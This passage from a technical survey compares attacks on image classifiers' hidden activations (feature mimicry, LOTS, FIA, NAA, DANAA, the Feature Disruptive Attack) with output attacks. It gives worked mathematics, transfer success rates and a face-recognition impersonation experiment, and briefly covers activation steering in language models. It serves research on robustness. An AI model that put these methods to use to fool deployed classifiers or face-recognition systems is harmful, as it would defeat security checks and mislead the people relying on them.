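A convolutional unit produces a map of activations, so the attacker also has to reduce the map to one number. If the attacker uses the map's peak value, the gradient passes through a single position, and the attack changes only the small part of the image that feeds that position. If the attacker uses the average, the gradient passes through every position where the unit is active.

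The search is PGD with $J$ in place of the classification loss. Each step moves every pixel value in the direction that raises $J$, and the projection then brings any value that has moved too far back within the budget. With a budget of 4 on the scale from 0 to 255, a value that started at 120 and has reached 125 goes back to 124, and one that started at 254 must stay between 250 and 255. Because the step uses only the sign of the gradient, only the proportions of the weights matter, and doubling them all changes nothing. The network has to run only as far as the chosen layer.

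### Copying the activations of another image

An attacker can also avoid choosing units and weights by copying a whole layer from a second picture. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, introduced this method, often called feature mimicry. They took a source image $I_s$, whose appearance they wanted to keep, and a guide image $I_g$, whose activations they wanted to imitate. With $\phi_k(I)$ as the activations of layer $k$, they solved

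$$\min_{I} \; \|\phi_k(I) - \phi_k(I_g)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|I - I_s\|_\infty < \delta$$

where $\delta$ is now the pixel budget, usually 10 out of 255. No class label appears in the objective.

Mimicry is closely related to suppression and promotion. Write $t_u$ for the activation of unit $u$ on the guide image. The direction that reduces half the squared distance fastest is

$$-\nabla_x \tfrac{1}{2}\|t - a(x)\|_2^2 = \sum_u \left(t_u - a_u(x)\right) \nabla_x a_u(x)$$

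Mimicry follows the gradient of a weighted sum of units, in which each unit's weight is its target value minus its current value. If the snow unit is at 1.0 on the ski resort and 0.1 on the guide photograph of a bedroom, its weight is −0.9 and the attack suppresses it. If the bed unit is at 0.3 on the ski resort and 1.5 on the guide, its weight is +1.2 and the attack promotes it. The weights shrink as the units approach their targets, so mimicry stops there, while an attack on a sum with fixed weights would keep pushing. Mimicry also moves units unrelated to the class, such as one that responds to a lamp in the guide photograph.

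Sabour and colleagues ran most of their tests on CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. For 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs, they altered one photograph, the source, so that its activations in FC7, a layer of 4,096 neurons near the output, matched those of the other, the guide. CaffeNet never gave the altered image the source's label, and in 95% of cases it gave the guide's label. Other networks gave the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases. On average, 54% of the altered images also fooled networks other than the one used to make them, though usually without producing the guide's label.

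In CaffeNet, an attack with a budget of 10 reduced the distance between the altered image and the guide in FC7 to an average of 12% of its starting value. In 71% of pairs, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours among real images. Attacks on earlier layers reduced the distance less, and in the second convolutional layer the same budget left 66% of it. Reconstructions of the altered image from its activations looked like the source in early layers and like the guide in late ones.

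An output attack preserves more of the original activity than mimicry does. Sabour and colleagues measured the overlap between the units active on the source and those active on the altered image, again as intersection over union. In the last convolutional layer, the overlap was 70% after an output attack and 33% after mimicry. In FC7, it was 39% and 12%. So mimicry switches off most of the units that responded to the source and switches on others, which fits its objective but is a much larger change than a wrong label requires.

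At least part of the weakness must come from the network's architecture, because small pixel changes can also push the deep layers of an untrained network, which has no snow unit, almost anywhere. Sabour and colleagues replaced CaffeNet's trained weights with random ones, arranged so that the weight vectors were perpendicular to one another, and repeated the attack. In FC7, a budget of 10 again left 12% of the distance to the guide. With ordinary random weights, it left 26%. The attack often failed on handwritten digits and low-resolution images unless the budget was large enough to make traces of the guide visible. It also often failed on FC7 after the network was trained further on a dataset of photographic styles.

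### Mimicry without a guide image

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, replaced the costly optimiser of Sabour and colleagues with simple gradient steps. Their method, layerwise origin-target synthesis or LOTS, follows the gradient

$$\eta^{(l)}(x_o, t) = \nabla_{x_o}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\left\|t - f^{(l)}(x_o)\right\|^2\right)$$

where $x_o$ is the original image, $f^{(l)}$ the activations of layer $l$, and $t$ any target the attacker likes. The target can come from one image, from the average of many, or from no image at all. LOTS extends an earlier method of theirs, called hot/cold, which lowered the score of the original class and raised that of a chosen one at the layer just before the softmax.

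Each step of LOTS divides the gradient by its largest entry, so that the most influential pixel value moves by exactly 1 out of 255 and the rest move by less. The attack subtracts the result from the image, clips the values to the valid range, and rounds a copy to whole numbers. The search ends when the rounded copy meets the attacker's goal, or after 500 steps. Until then, it continues from the unrounded version, because rounding at every step would erase the smallest changes. LOTS concentrates its changes more than PGD, which moves every pixel value by the same amount. LOTS also has no projection step, so it sets no fixed limit on the total change, and the experimenters judge afterwards how visible the change is.

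Face recognition is an obvious use for these attacks because many face recognition systems have no output classes. They compare the activations of a new photograph with a stored average for each person and accept a match if the distance is small enough. Rozsa and colleagues took photographs of twelve people and tried to get each one recognized as every one of about 2,600 identities. When the system matched by distance and the attack targeted a person's stored average, it succeeded every time. When the same network classified the photographs through its output layer, attacks on the hidden layer succeeded about 98.3% of the time and attacks on the softmax layer about 98.4%.

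Comparing success rates between systems is less informative than it looks because success means something different in each. A distance system accepts any face within a threshold, which Rozsa and colleagues set so that one impostor in 1,000 would pass without any attack. A classifier has to score the target above every other identity. Comparing the hidden-layer and output attacks on the classifier is fairer, and their success rates hardly differ. The hidden-layer attack made less visible changes for ten of the twelve people, according to a similarity measure designed to approximate human vision. But the output attack was also a version of LOTS, and the experiment included neither PGD nor C&W.

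### A worked example with three units

A small example shows why an attacker would combine suppression with promotion. Suppose a classifier reads three hidden units and computes the scores of two classes as

$$A = 2(\text{snow}) + 1(\text{mountain}), \qquad B = 2(\text{bed})$$

For a photograph of a ski resort, the activations are 1.0 for snow, 0.8 for mountain and 0.3 for bed. Class A scores 2.8 and class B scores 0.6, so A leads by 2.2. How far must the activations move before the scores tie?

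A change $d$ to the three activations alters the lead by $w \cdot d$, where $w = (2, 1, -2)$ lists how strongly the lead depends on each unit. The attacker needs $w \cdot d = -2.2$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that $|w \cdot d|$ cannot exceed $\|w\|\,\|d\|$, and the two are equal only when $d$ points along $w$ or directly against it. The shortest change therefore points against $w$, and its length is

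$$\|d\| = \frac{2.2}{\|w\|} = \frac{2.2}{\sqrt{2^2 + 1^2 + (-2)^2}} = \frac{2.2}{3} \approx 0.73$$

*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) derives the same rule for linear classifiers in general: an adversarial example needs only a small change when the score is small compared with the length of the weight vector. The change itself is

$$d = -\frac{2.2}{9}\,(2, 1, -2) \approx (-0.489,\; -0.244,\; +0.489)$$

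An attacker who can only suppress units is limited to those with weights 2 and 1, and needs a change of length $2.2/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.98$. An attacker who can only promote units is limited to the bed unit, which has weight 2, and needs a change of length $2.2/2 = 1.10$.

| Method | Change in snow | Change in mountain | Change in bed | Length | Both scores at the tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression alone | −0.88 | −0.44 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
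| Promotion alone | 0 | 0 | +1.10 | 1.10 | 2.80 |
| Both | −0.489 | −0.244 | +0.489 | 0.73 | 1.58 |

Any slightly larger change in the same direction makes B win. Combining suppression and promotion requires a change a quarter shorter than suppression alone and a third shorter than promotion alone, because each extra unit adds its squared weight under the square root. Xu and colleagues found a similar effect in pixels, where an attack confined to the regions that supported the true class needed more distortion.

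The advantage depends on how one measures length. If the budget limits each unit's change separately, every unit can change by the full amount $r$, and the lead falls by $2r + r + 2r = 5r$. The scores then tie at $r = 0.44$, compared with 0.73 for suppression alone and 1.10 for promotion alone.

In this example, the weighted sum that the attacker maximises, 2(bed) − 2(snow) − 1(mountain), equals B minus A. Attacking all the units of the last hidden layer with the classifier's own weights is therefore the same as attacking the output. The two attacks differ only if the attacker leaves out some units, weights them differently or targets an earlier layer.

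### From activations to pixels

So far the attacker has moved the activations freely, but in a real internal-feature attack, one change to the pixels has to produce all three activation changes. Goodfellow and colleagues show that if a unit responds linearly to each of $n$ input values, with an average absolute gradient of $m$, then moving every value by $\varepsilon$ in the helpful direction changes the activation by $\varepsilon m n$.

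A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. Suppose the snow unit's average absolute gradient is 0.0002, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and the budget is 4/255. Then

$$\Delta a \approx \frac{4}{255} \times 0.0002 \times 150{,}528 \approx 0.47$$

which is almost the whole reduction in snow that the combined attack calls for. Random noise of the same size would achieve very little, because its effects mostly cancel. If all the gradients had the same magnitude, noise with random signs would typically move the unit by about 0.0012, nearly 400 times less. As Goodfellow and colleagues point out, the expected effect of such noise along any fixed direction is zero.

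But one unit can move by 0.47 only if the whole perturbation is chosen to move that unit. Suppose all three units have gradients of this average size. A's lead can then fall by at most $5 \times 0.47 = 2.36$, just more than the 2.2 required, and only if the same pixel changes lower snow, lower mountain and raise bed. If the three gradients are unrelated, with entries that follow a bell curve, their weighted combination has an average magnitude of $3 \times 0.0002$. The lead then falls by about 1.42, and the attacker needs a budget slightly above 6/255 to lower it by 2.2. If every change that lowers snow lowers bed equally, those two effects cancel, and the mountain unit alone lowers the lead, by 0.47.

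### What the linear estimate leaves out

Those three outcomes differ because the units share pixels. To put this in general terms, collect the gradients of the three units as the rows of a matrix $G$, so that a pixel change $\delta$ alters the activations by about $G\delta$. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of $\delta$, the best pixel change is proportional to $-G^{\top}w$, and the activations then move in proportion to

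$$-GG^{\top}w$$

The matrix $GG^{\top}$ measures how much each pair of units' gradients overlap. The activations change in the ideal proportions of −2, −1 and +2 only if no pair overlaps and all the gradients are equally long. Otherwise, the smallest pixel change that achieves the attack's goal does not produce the smallest change in the activations. To first order, two units with proportional gradients cannot change independently.

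Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, proved the same formula for the class scores of a small linear network and checked it against PGD. The perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones, while random directions scored about zero. They then trained vision transformers on small photographs with a narrow layer before the output, which forces the directions for different classes to overlap. One attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". With ten classes and a layer of only two dimensions, the overlaps predicted these side effects with a correlation of 0.89. When they widened the layer to ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. An attacker who targets a few units is therefore likely to move others,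 but how many depends on how much the network's features overlap.

The ReLU function also prevents activations from falling below zero. In the worked example, this limit doesn't matter because suppression alone leaves snow at 0.12 and mountain at 0.36. If mountain had started at 0.2, the formula would have given −0.12, so the attacker would have had to stop mountain at zero and make the rest of the reduction in snow. If the bed unit had been at zero, suppression could at best have produced a tie at zero. The ReLU doesn't limit how far a unit can be promoted, but a unit that is off everywhere in the image has a gradient of zero after the ReLU, so PGD has no information about how to turn it on. The usual remedy is to target the value before the ReLU, as Rozsa and colleagues did in their face recognition experiments.

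A ReLU network is linear only within small regions of input space, and its slope changes at each border. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) gives a method for finding these borders exactly along a line between two images. The path from an image to its adversarial version crossed many borders, significantly more than a path in a random direction. When Sabour and colleagues optimised their attack against a linear approximation of the network at the source image, the altered images kept at least 80% of their distance from the guide. With the real network, the attack could cut the distance to half or less, even in the second convolutional layer. The estimate of 0.47 therefore describes only the start of the path. PGD recalculates the gradient at every step for this reason, and it may move a unit much further than the first gradient suggests, or less far.

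### Activation editing and its budget

Activation editing adds a change $d$ of limited size directly to the activations, without changing the pixels. For the three units, an edit of length 0.73 ties the scores, and the pixels the units share don't constrain it. This length and the 4/255 pixel change that the classifier tolerates can't be meaningfully compared as they stand, so they don't show that the hidden layer is weaker than the input.

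One obstacle is the scale. A pixel value has a fixed range, but a hidden activation doesn't. Multiply the weights and the constant that feed the snow unit by 10, and divide its outgoing weight by 10. The classifier gives the same answer to every image, but snow now stands at 10 with a weight of 0.2. The shortest edit that ties the scores becomes

$$\frac{2.2}{\sqrt{0.2^2 + 1^2 + 2^2}} \approx 0.98$$

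instead of 0.73. By the editor's measure the network has become a third more robust, though nothing about its behaviour has changed. Training can exploit the same loophole. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks against perturbations of their hidden units, the networks simply learned very large activations, which made the perturbations small by comparison. Dividing each activation by its usual variation on natural images removes this problem.

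An edit to internal units may create a state that no image produces, even if each unit's new value is copied from a real image. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves this for a simple case in which the natural activations of two units fill a disc of radius $r$. If an edit combines the first coordinate of an image at the right edge of the disc with the second coordinate of an image at the top, the result lies $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre, outside the disc, although each coordinate is a normal value for its unit. The paper extends the argument to every shape except a box aligned with the axes.

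There is a stronger theorem for language models, which engineers often steer by adding a fixed vector to the hidden activations. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under practical assumptions, almost surely no prompt produces exactly the steered activations, because prompts consist of discrete tokens and can reach only isolated points in a continuous space. The theorem leaves open whether some prompt comes close. It also carries over poorly to photographs, where an attacker can adjust 150,528 values by small amounts to reach a state that involves only a few units. For a classifier, whether some image produces a given edit has to be tested case by case.

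Checking that an edit stays close to natural activations isn't a reliable substitute for that test. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes experiments with hidden pathways planted inside language models to show which edits gave the expected answer by a route the model doesn't normally use. In its task about gender, distance from natural activations was worse than chance at identifying these edits. Edits found by optimisation were especially prone to this fault. When the planted pathways were available, 81% to 100% of the successful optimised edits on that task relied mainly on those pathways.

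*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (Fort, 2025; first released in 2023) was an early attempt to compare activation editing with input attacks on a common scale, the number of bits an attacker controls. In a language model with 70 million parameters, each input token has 512 activations of 16 bits, or 8,192 bits. An attacker who controlled the activations of one token could dictate about 24 output tokens. An attacker who could only replace input tokens, each worth about 16 bits, needed to replace about eight to dictate one output token. Editing one token's activations was therefore about 200 times as effective as replacing one token. Per bit, the difference was much smaller and favored input attacks, because controlling one bit of output took about 22 bits of activations but only about 8 bits of input text.

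The count helps correct the impression that hidden layers are far weaker than inputs, but it doesn't provide a way to convert between pixel and activation attacks on image classifiers. It measures how many settings the attacker can choose from and ignores how large the changes are. Under a budget of 4/255, each of the 150,528 input values can take up to nine settings, which gives a pixel attacker about 477,000 bits. An attacker who edits three 16-bit activations has only 48 bits, but can still change the label in the worked example. Fort also used gradient descent for the activations and a greedy search for the tokens, so some of the remaining difference may come from the search methods.

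Later work tends to measure edits by their effects. *SteerCheck* (2026) compares steering vectors for language models only after scaling them to disturb the model equally on a set of neutral prompts. Its budget is

$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{edit}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the edited model's output probabilities depart from the original ones. Rescaling a hidden unit has no effect on this number. But the budget holds only for the chosen prompts and model, and it makes edits comparable with one another, not with changes to the input.

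For images, the more direct solution is to measure everything in pixels. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) does this in a related setting, where the attacker searches the compressed internal space of an image generator instead of the classifier's hidden layers. A limit in that space has no principled equivalent in pixels, so the method decodes each candidate into an image and penalises any pixel change that exceeds the budget. An attacker can do the same with an edited layer by using the edited activations as the target $t$ in a mimicry attack and finding the smallest pixel budget at which some image comes close enough to them to change the label. Kumari and colleagues did the first part of this when they searched for pixels that would reproduce their edits.

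## Do attacks on internal units succeed more often than attacks on the output?

Attacks on internal features seldom succeed more often than attacks on the output when the attacker can inspect the model. On unseen models, they long had a large advantage over simple output attacks, but better output attacks have since overtaken them. These success rates are directly comparable because both types of attack work under the same kind of limit on pixel changes.

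### On the model the attacker can inspect

An output attack already reaches every hidden unit that matters, because of the chain rule. If $L$ is the classification loss and $a_u$ are the activations of a layer that all the information passes through, then

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_u \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_u}\,\nabla_x a_u$$

The attack therefore follows a weighted sum of hidden units, just as an internal-feature attack does. Each weight measures how much the loss currently depends on that unit, and the attack recalculates the weights at every step. For the ski resort photograph, the snow unit gets a large negative weight, and a unit with no influence on the label gets a weight of zero. An attacker who lists the units separately may leave some out or weight them badly.

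On the inspected model, an internal-feature attack can outperform an output attack with the same budget only where the output attack's search fails. Both attacks can choose from the same altered images, so if the internal-feature attack finds one that changes the label, a perfect search for label changes would also have succeeded.

Most measurements fit this argument. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) compared their internal-feature attack, NAA, with the momentum method, an output attack that accumulates gradients over steps so that no single step sets the direction. Both attacks used an L∞ budget of 16/255 and ten steps. On the four networks the attacks had access to, the momentum method succeeded on 99.2% to 100% of images and NAA on 93.0% to 98.2%.

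The Feature Disruptive Attack, which Ganeshan, Vivek and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, designed to corrupt every layer at once, is a partial exception. They allowed a budget of 4/255 and five steps:

| Inspected network | PGD on the output | Feature Disruptive Attack |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 99.9% | 97.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 99.5% | 97.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 94.2% | 99.6% |
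| PNASNet | 92.6% | 99.0% |

Ganeshan and colleagues attribute PGD's lower scores on the last two networks to vanishing gradients, where the signal from the output fades on its way back to the pixels. If so, images that changed the label existed, but PGD missed them. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, which used the larger budget, more steps and momentum, the output attack fooled Inception-ResNet-v2 on 99.2% of images.

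The internal objective does affect how badly the classifier goes wrong, which success rates don't measure. On ResNet-152, PGD typically replaced the correct label with a similar one, which had ranked 21st on average before the attack. Under the Feature Disruptive Attack, the new label had ranked 413th on average. The original label also fell further, to an average rank of 380 out of 1,000, compared with 247 under PGD. Just before the output layer, the cosine distance between clean and attacked activations was 0.81, compared with 0.49 under PGD. All of these comparisons fix the pixel budget and count successes, so they don't show which attack could succeed with less distortion.

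### Why shared features could help on unseen models

An output attack made on a substitute model exploits anything that changes that model's loss, including quirks that no other network has. But two networks trained on the same photographs probably both learn to detect fur, wheels and foliage in their middle layers, even if they combine these features differently afterwards. An attack that disrupts these features in one network should therefore also disrupt them in the other.

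*Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) and its follow-up, *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability* (2020), looked for this effect inside the unseen model. The first paper uses small auxiliary models that estimate the probability of a class from the activations of one layer. The "disruption" of a layer is the rise in the estimated probability of the attacker's target class. The follow-up measured disruption over 5,000 altered images per method. A targeted output attack caused very little disruption anywhere in the unseen model, while attacks on hidden layers caused more, especially when they targeted several layers at once. Because the hidden-layer attacks optimise a similar quantity on the substitute, only the result on the unseen model is informative, and it supports the idea of shared features. The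 maximum disruption in an unseen model also depended on the substitute. It was around 80% with ResNet-50 or DenseNet-121, but around 40% with VGG-19.

### From disrupting features to weighting them

The earliest internal-feature attacks designed to transfer to other models pushed a layer's activations as far as possible from their clean values. They treated all units alike, so they could raise units that support the correct class, which works against the attacker.

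The Feature Disruptive Attack tries to separate the two kinds of unit, and unlike feature mimicry it needs no guide image. At each position in a layer, it compares each unit's clean activation with the mean over all units there. It assumes that activations above the mean support the current label and that the others don't, and for each layer $l$ it maximises

$$\log \left\| a_{\text{below}}(x+\delta) \right\|_2 - \log \left\| a_{\text{above}}(x+\delta) \right\|_2$$

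then adds up the results over all layers. Ganeshan and colleagues acknowledge that a high activation doesn't always support the prediction, but found the rule usable in practice.

The Feature Disruptive attack also works against a system that writes captions for photographs. The captioner started from a public Inception-v3 network and was trained further, and the attacker had only the public version. On clean images, the captions scored 103.2 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with captions written by people. PGD images reduced the score to 48.0, and Feature Disruptive images reduced it to 4.9, close to the 2.8 that the system scored on pure noise. Damaging the features can therefore disable another task that relies on them. However, the captioner was built from the attacked network, so this transfer is easier than transfer to an independently trained model.

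The Feature Importance-aware Attack, or FIA, replaces the comparison with the mean by an estimate of how much each activation matters to the class. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, began with the gradient of the correct class's logit with respect to each activation in one middle layer. They found this gradient noisy, with large values far from the object. To reduce the noise, they made 30 copies of the image, dropped a random 30% of the pixels from each, and added up the gradients:

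$$\bar{g}_u = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{n=1}^{30} \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_u}\left(x \odot M_n\right)$$

where $F$ is the logit, $M_n$ a random mask of zeros and ones, and $C$ a constant that sets the overall length of the weights to one. The idea is that features of the object survive the missing pixels, while quirks of the substitute vary from copy to copy and cancel out. The attack then minimises $\sum_u \bar{g}_u\, a_u(x+\delta)$, which suppresses activations with positive weights and promotes those with negative ones.

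With a budget of 16/255 and Inception-v3 as the substitute, the momentum method fooled an unseen ResNet-50 on 33.1% of images and FIA fooled it on 70.4%. A stronger output attack, which randomly resizes and pads the image and spreads its changes over patches, reached 61.8%, so most of FIA's apparent gain comes from the choice of baseline. In a separate test, Wang, Guo and colleagues attacked the same layer with no weights, with weights from the single clean image, and with weights averaged over masked copies of the image. The averaged weights did much better every time. This is good evidence that averaging helps, but the test didn't include an output attack that averaged its gradients over the same masked copies.

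### The Neuron Attribution-based Attack

Zhang and colleagues argued that gradients taken near the original image suffer from saturation. Suppose a class score depends on the snow unit's activation $a$ as $F = \min(2a, 1)$. The score rises from 0 to 1 as $a$ rises from 0 to 0.5, and further increases in $a$ don't change it. On a photograph where $a = 1$, the gradient is zero, so the unit appears unimportant although it supplies the entire score.

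The Neuron Attribution-based Attack, NAA, deals with this by following the image from black to its full brightness. Let $b$ be an all-black image and $x_\alpha = b + \alpha(x - b)$ a dimmed version of the photograph, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1. Integrating the gradient over this path gives the total attribution

$$A = \sum_i (x_i - b_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x_\alpha)\, d\alpha = F(x) - F(b)$$

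where $i$ runs over the pixel values. If the score of a black image is close to zero, $A$ is close to $F(x)$. The chain rule divides this total among the units of any chosen layer:

$$A_u = \sum_i (x_i - b_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_u}(x_\alpha)\, \frac{\partial a_u}{\partial x_i}(x_\alpha)\, d\alpha, \qquad \sum_u A_u = A$$

The second equation is the *completeness* property, which means that the attributions of the units add up to the whole score. In the snow example, the gradient is 2 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so it averages 1. The change in activation is also 1, so the unit's attribution is 1 × 1 = 1, which is full credit.

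Calculating every $A_u$ exactly would take nearly a million gradient operations for each point on the path. Zhang and colleagues therefore assumed that the two gradients inside the integral vary independently along the path, which lets them average each one separately:

$$A_u \approx \left(a_u(x) - a_u(b)\right) \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_{m=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_u}(x_{m/n})$$

They used $n = 30$. The attributions still add up exactly to the total if the assumption holds, but in a real network it may hold only roughly. The attack replaces $a_u(x)$ with the activation on the altered image, keeps the averaged gradient fixed, and minimises

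$$\sum_{A_u \ge 0} f_p(A_u) \;-\; \gamma \sum_{A_u < 0} f_n(-A_u)$$

The first sum covers units that support the correct class, and the second covers units that count against it. The functions $f_p$ and $f_n$ can emphasize large or small attributions, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two groups. Zhang and colleagues tried logarithms, square roots, squares and exponentials, but linear functions with $\gamma = 1$ transferred best. Promotion was therefore as useful as suppression. Promotion here means raising any activation that counts against the correct class, whether or not it supports a chosen wrong class.

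With these settings, the objective is a fixed weighted sum of activations. NAA and FIA thus follow the same kind of gradient as an output attack and differ only in the weights. The output attack computes its weights from the current altered image, while NAA and FIA average theirs over many versions of the original and then keep them fixed.

Zhang and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs in ten steps, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table averages their results over the three other ordinary networks and over five adversarially trained versions of the Inception networks.

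| Substitute | Three unseen ordinary networks: momentum / FIA / NAA | Five adversarially trained networks: momentum / FIA / NAA |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 37.9% / 78.0% / 81.5% | 16.6% / 39.4% / 51.4% |
| Inception-v4 | 47.4% / 78.2% / 80.8% | 18.2% / 37.4% / 47.8% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 50.9% / 76.6% / 78.3% | 22.9% / 51.9% / 59.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 49.0% / 81.0% / 84.8% | 22.7% / 47.9% / 60.7% |

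The gain over the momentum method is large everywhere, but it shrinks when both attacks randomly transform the image before each gradient calculation. With ResNet-152 as the substitute, the momentum method's average success rate on the three ordinary networks was then 78.1% and NAA's was 91.0%, so the gap fell from 36 points to 13.

The five adversarially trained networks are also less robust than their name suggests. Ganeshan and colleagues found that ordinary PGD with access to the adversarially trained Inception-v3 fooled it on 97.9% of images at half this budget. Zhang and colleagues separately tested a network trained against PGD. With the random transformations and Inception-v3 as the substitute, the momentum method fooled it on 42.6% of images and NAA on 46.8%.

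*DANAA* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a double adversarial neuron attribution attack, which averages the units' importance over a path that starts at the photograph, rather than one that brightens a black image in a straight line. The path follows the gradient of the output in small steps, with random noise added to each. Its points are closer to the images an attacker would produce. At the same budget of 16/255, DANAA's success rate on the adversarially trained networks was higher than NAA's by an average of 7.1 percentage points, and by 9.0 at most. For attacks built on Inception-v3 and tested on an unseen ResNet-152, the success rate rose from 74.7% with NAA to 80.3% with DANAA.

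Comparisons across these papers need care, because each team reruns its rivals' attacks. The Feature Disruptive Attack fooled the ResNet-152 it had access to on 89.1% of images in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but on 26.2% in Jin and colleagues' tests of the same network. The FIA experiments, from which Zhang and colleagues took their protocol, also restricted the attack to a single middle layer, though Ganeshan and colleagues designed it for all layers. This restriction probably explains why the attack's success rate on Inception-v3 fell to 81.3% in the FIA experiments, despite a budget four times as large as in the original tests.

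### Comparisons under equal conditions

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) removed some of these differences in their benchmark, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, by running more than a hundred attacks in one framework. Their untargeted tests mostly used the same 1,000 images, ResNet-50 as the substitute model, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ten steps. The targets included vision transformers and an adversarially trained network.

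| Attack | Objective | ResNet-50 (inspected) | VGG-16 | Vision transformer | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | Output | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 40.6% |
| Momentum with path-averaged gradients | Output | 100.0% | 69.0% | 24.8% | 41.2% |
| FIA | Hidden layer | 98.0% | 71.2% | 12.6% | 41.1% |
| NAA | Hidden layer | 84.7% | 61.6% | 19.5% | 40.3% |
| DANAA | Hidden layer | 96.8% | 86.3% | 23.4% | 43.4% |
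| BFA | Hidden layer | 98.4% | 94.1% | 52.7% | 44.6% |
| MEF | Output | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% | 47.6% |
| OPS | Output | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 60.9% |

BFA refines FIA's weights by gathering them from intermediate images during an attack. MEF searches for altered images whose close neighbours also fool the substitute, and OPS averages gradients over many transformed and randomly perturbed copies. FIA did slightly worse than the plain momentum method against the transformer, so its advantage among convolutional networks didn't extend to that architecture. BFA did much better, but MEF and OPS, which have no hidden-layer objective, beat it on all three unseen networks.

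The attack in the second row comes close to providing the comparison missing from the FIA experiments. It averages gradients along a path, as NAA does, but keeps an output objective. It beat NAA on every network in the table. At least part of the older methods' success therefore probably came from averaging away the substitute model's quirks, which an attacker can do with either an internal or an output objective.

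The figures for the adversarially trained target are hard to interpret. Nearly all are between 40% and 50%, and even an iterative output attack without momentum, which transfers badly elsewhere, reached 39.7%. Wang, Ge and colleagues count any wrong label as a success, so the target may have misclassified many of these images without any attack. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual alternative, which counts only images that fooled the substitute first, but this wouldn't remove the problem either.

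Attacks with the same budget and number of steps can also require different amounts of computation. FIA calculates its weights once, from 30 copies, and then takes ten steps, for about 40 gradient calculations. An attack that averages over 30 copies at every step needs 300 over the same ten steps. Wang, Ge and colleagues warn that comparing different families of attack can mislead, partly because an attacker can combine them. In *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025), for example, a newer hidden-layer attack combined with random image transformations beat the best earlier hidden-layer attack with the same transformations by about 3 to 4 percentage points. The benchmark is good evidence that strong transfer doesn't require a hidden-layer objective, but weaker evidence that such an objective adds nothing.

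In targeted attacks, the advantage of attacking hidden layers is even less clear. Feature-space fine-tuning (FFT) strengthens features of the target class in a middle layer and suppresses those of the original class. It made the inspected ResNet-50 give the chosen label for 97.3% of images, compared with 57.2% for an attack that raises the target's logit. But another attack on the output reached 100%, so the logit attack's low score doesn't reflect a limit of output attacks in general. FFT did worse than the logit attack on all seven unseen ordinary networks, including VGG-16 (11.5% against 22.8%) and the vision transformer (1.9% against 2.4%). These results don't fit the benchmark's conclusion that attacks on intermediate features consistently transfer better than attacks on logits.

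### The choice of layer

The best layer for an internal-feature attack depends on the attacker's goal. When Zhang and colleagues ran NAA on different layers of Inception-v3, the deep layers worked best against Inception-v3 itself, while middle layers transferred best to other networks. Wang, Guo and colleagues also found that middle layers transferred best in Inception-v3 and VGG-16. They explain that early layers haven't yet separated the classes and that late layers have become specific to one network. The NAA results for deep layers fit this explanation.

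However, "middle" only loosely specifies which layer to attack, a choice that output attacks don't require. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) chooses the layer separately for each architecture and attack. On the same ResNet-50, it uses a layer in the fourth group of convolutions for FIA and one in the third group for NAA. Wang, Guo and colleagues tried a few middle layers and kept the one that worked best. An attacker who can't test against the real target would have to choose the layer using other models, so published success rates may be somewhat optimistic.

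### Important activations and concept units

None of these attacks involves checking whether the targeted activations match anything people can name. FIA and NAA assign each unit a separate weight at every position in its feature map, so they may suppress a unit in the middle of the image and promote the same unit at the edge. FIA's weights concentrate on the main object in the examples that Wang, Guo and colleagues show, but a unit that is active where there is a dog doesn't necessarily detect dogs.

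The attacked layers are also mostly earlier than those where concept units for objects are common. In VGG-16, FIA attacks the seventh of 13 convolutional layers, whereas the snow and bed units that Bau and colleagues studied were in the last. In Inception-ResNet-v2, FIA and NAA attack a convolution before the first of the network's large repeated blocks. Xu and colleagues found that concept units in shallow layers mostly match colours and textures. Attacks on such layers may therefore transfer because they disrupt textures or patterns with no name, rather than a concept such as snow.

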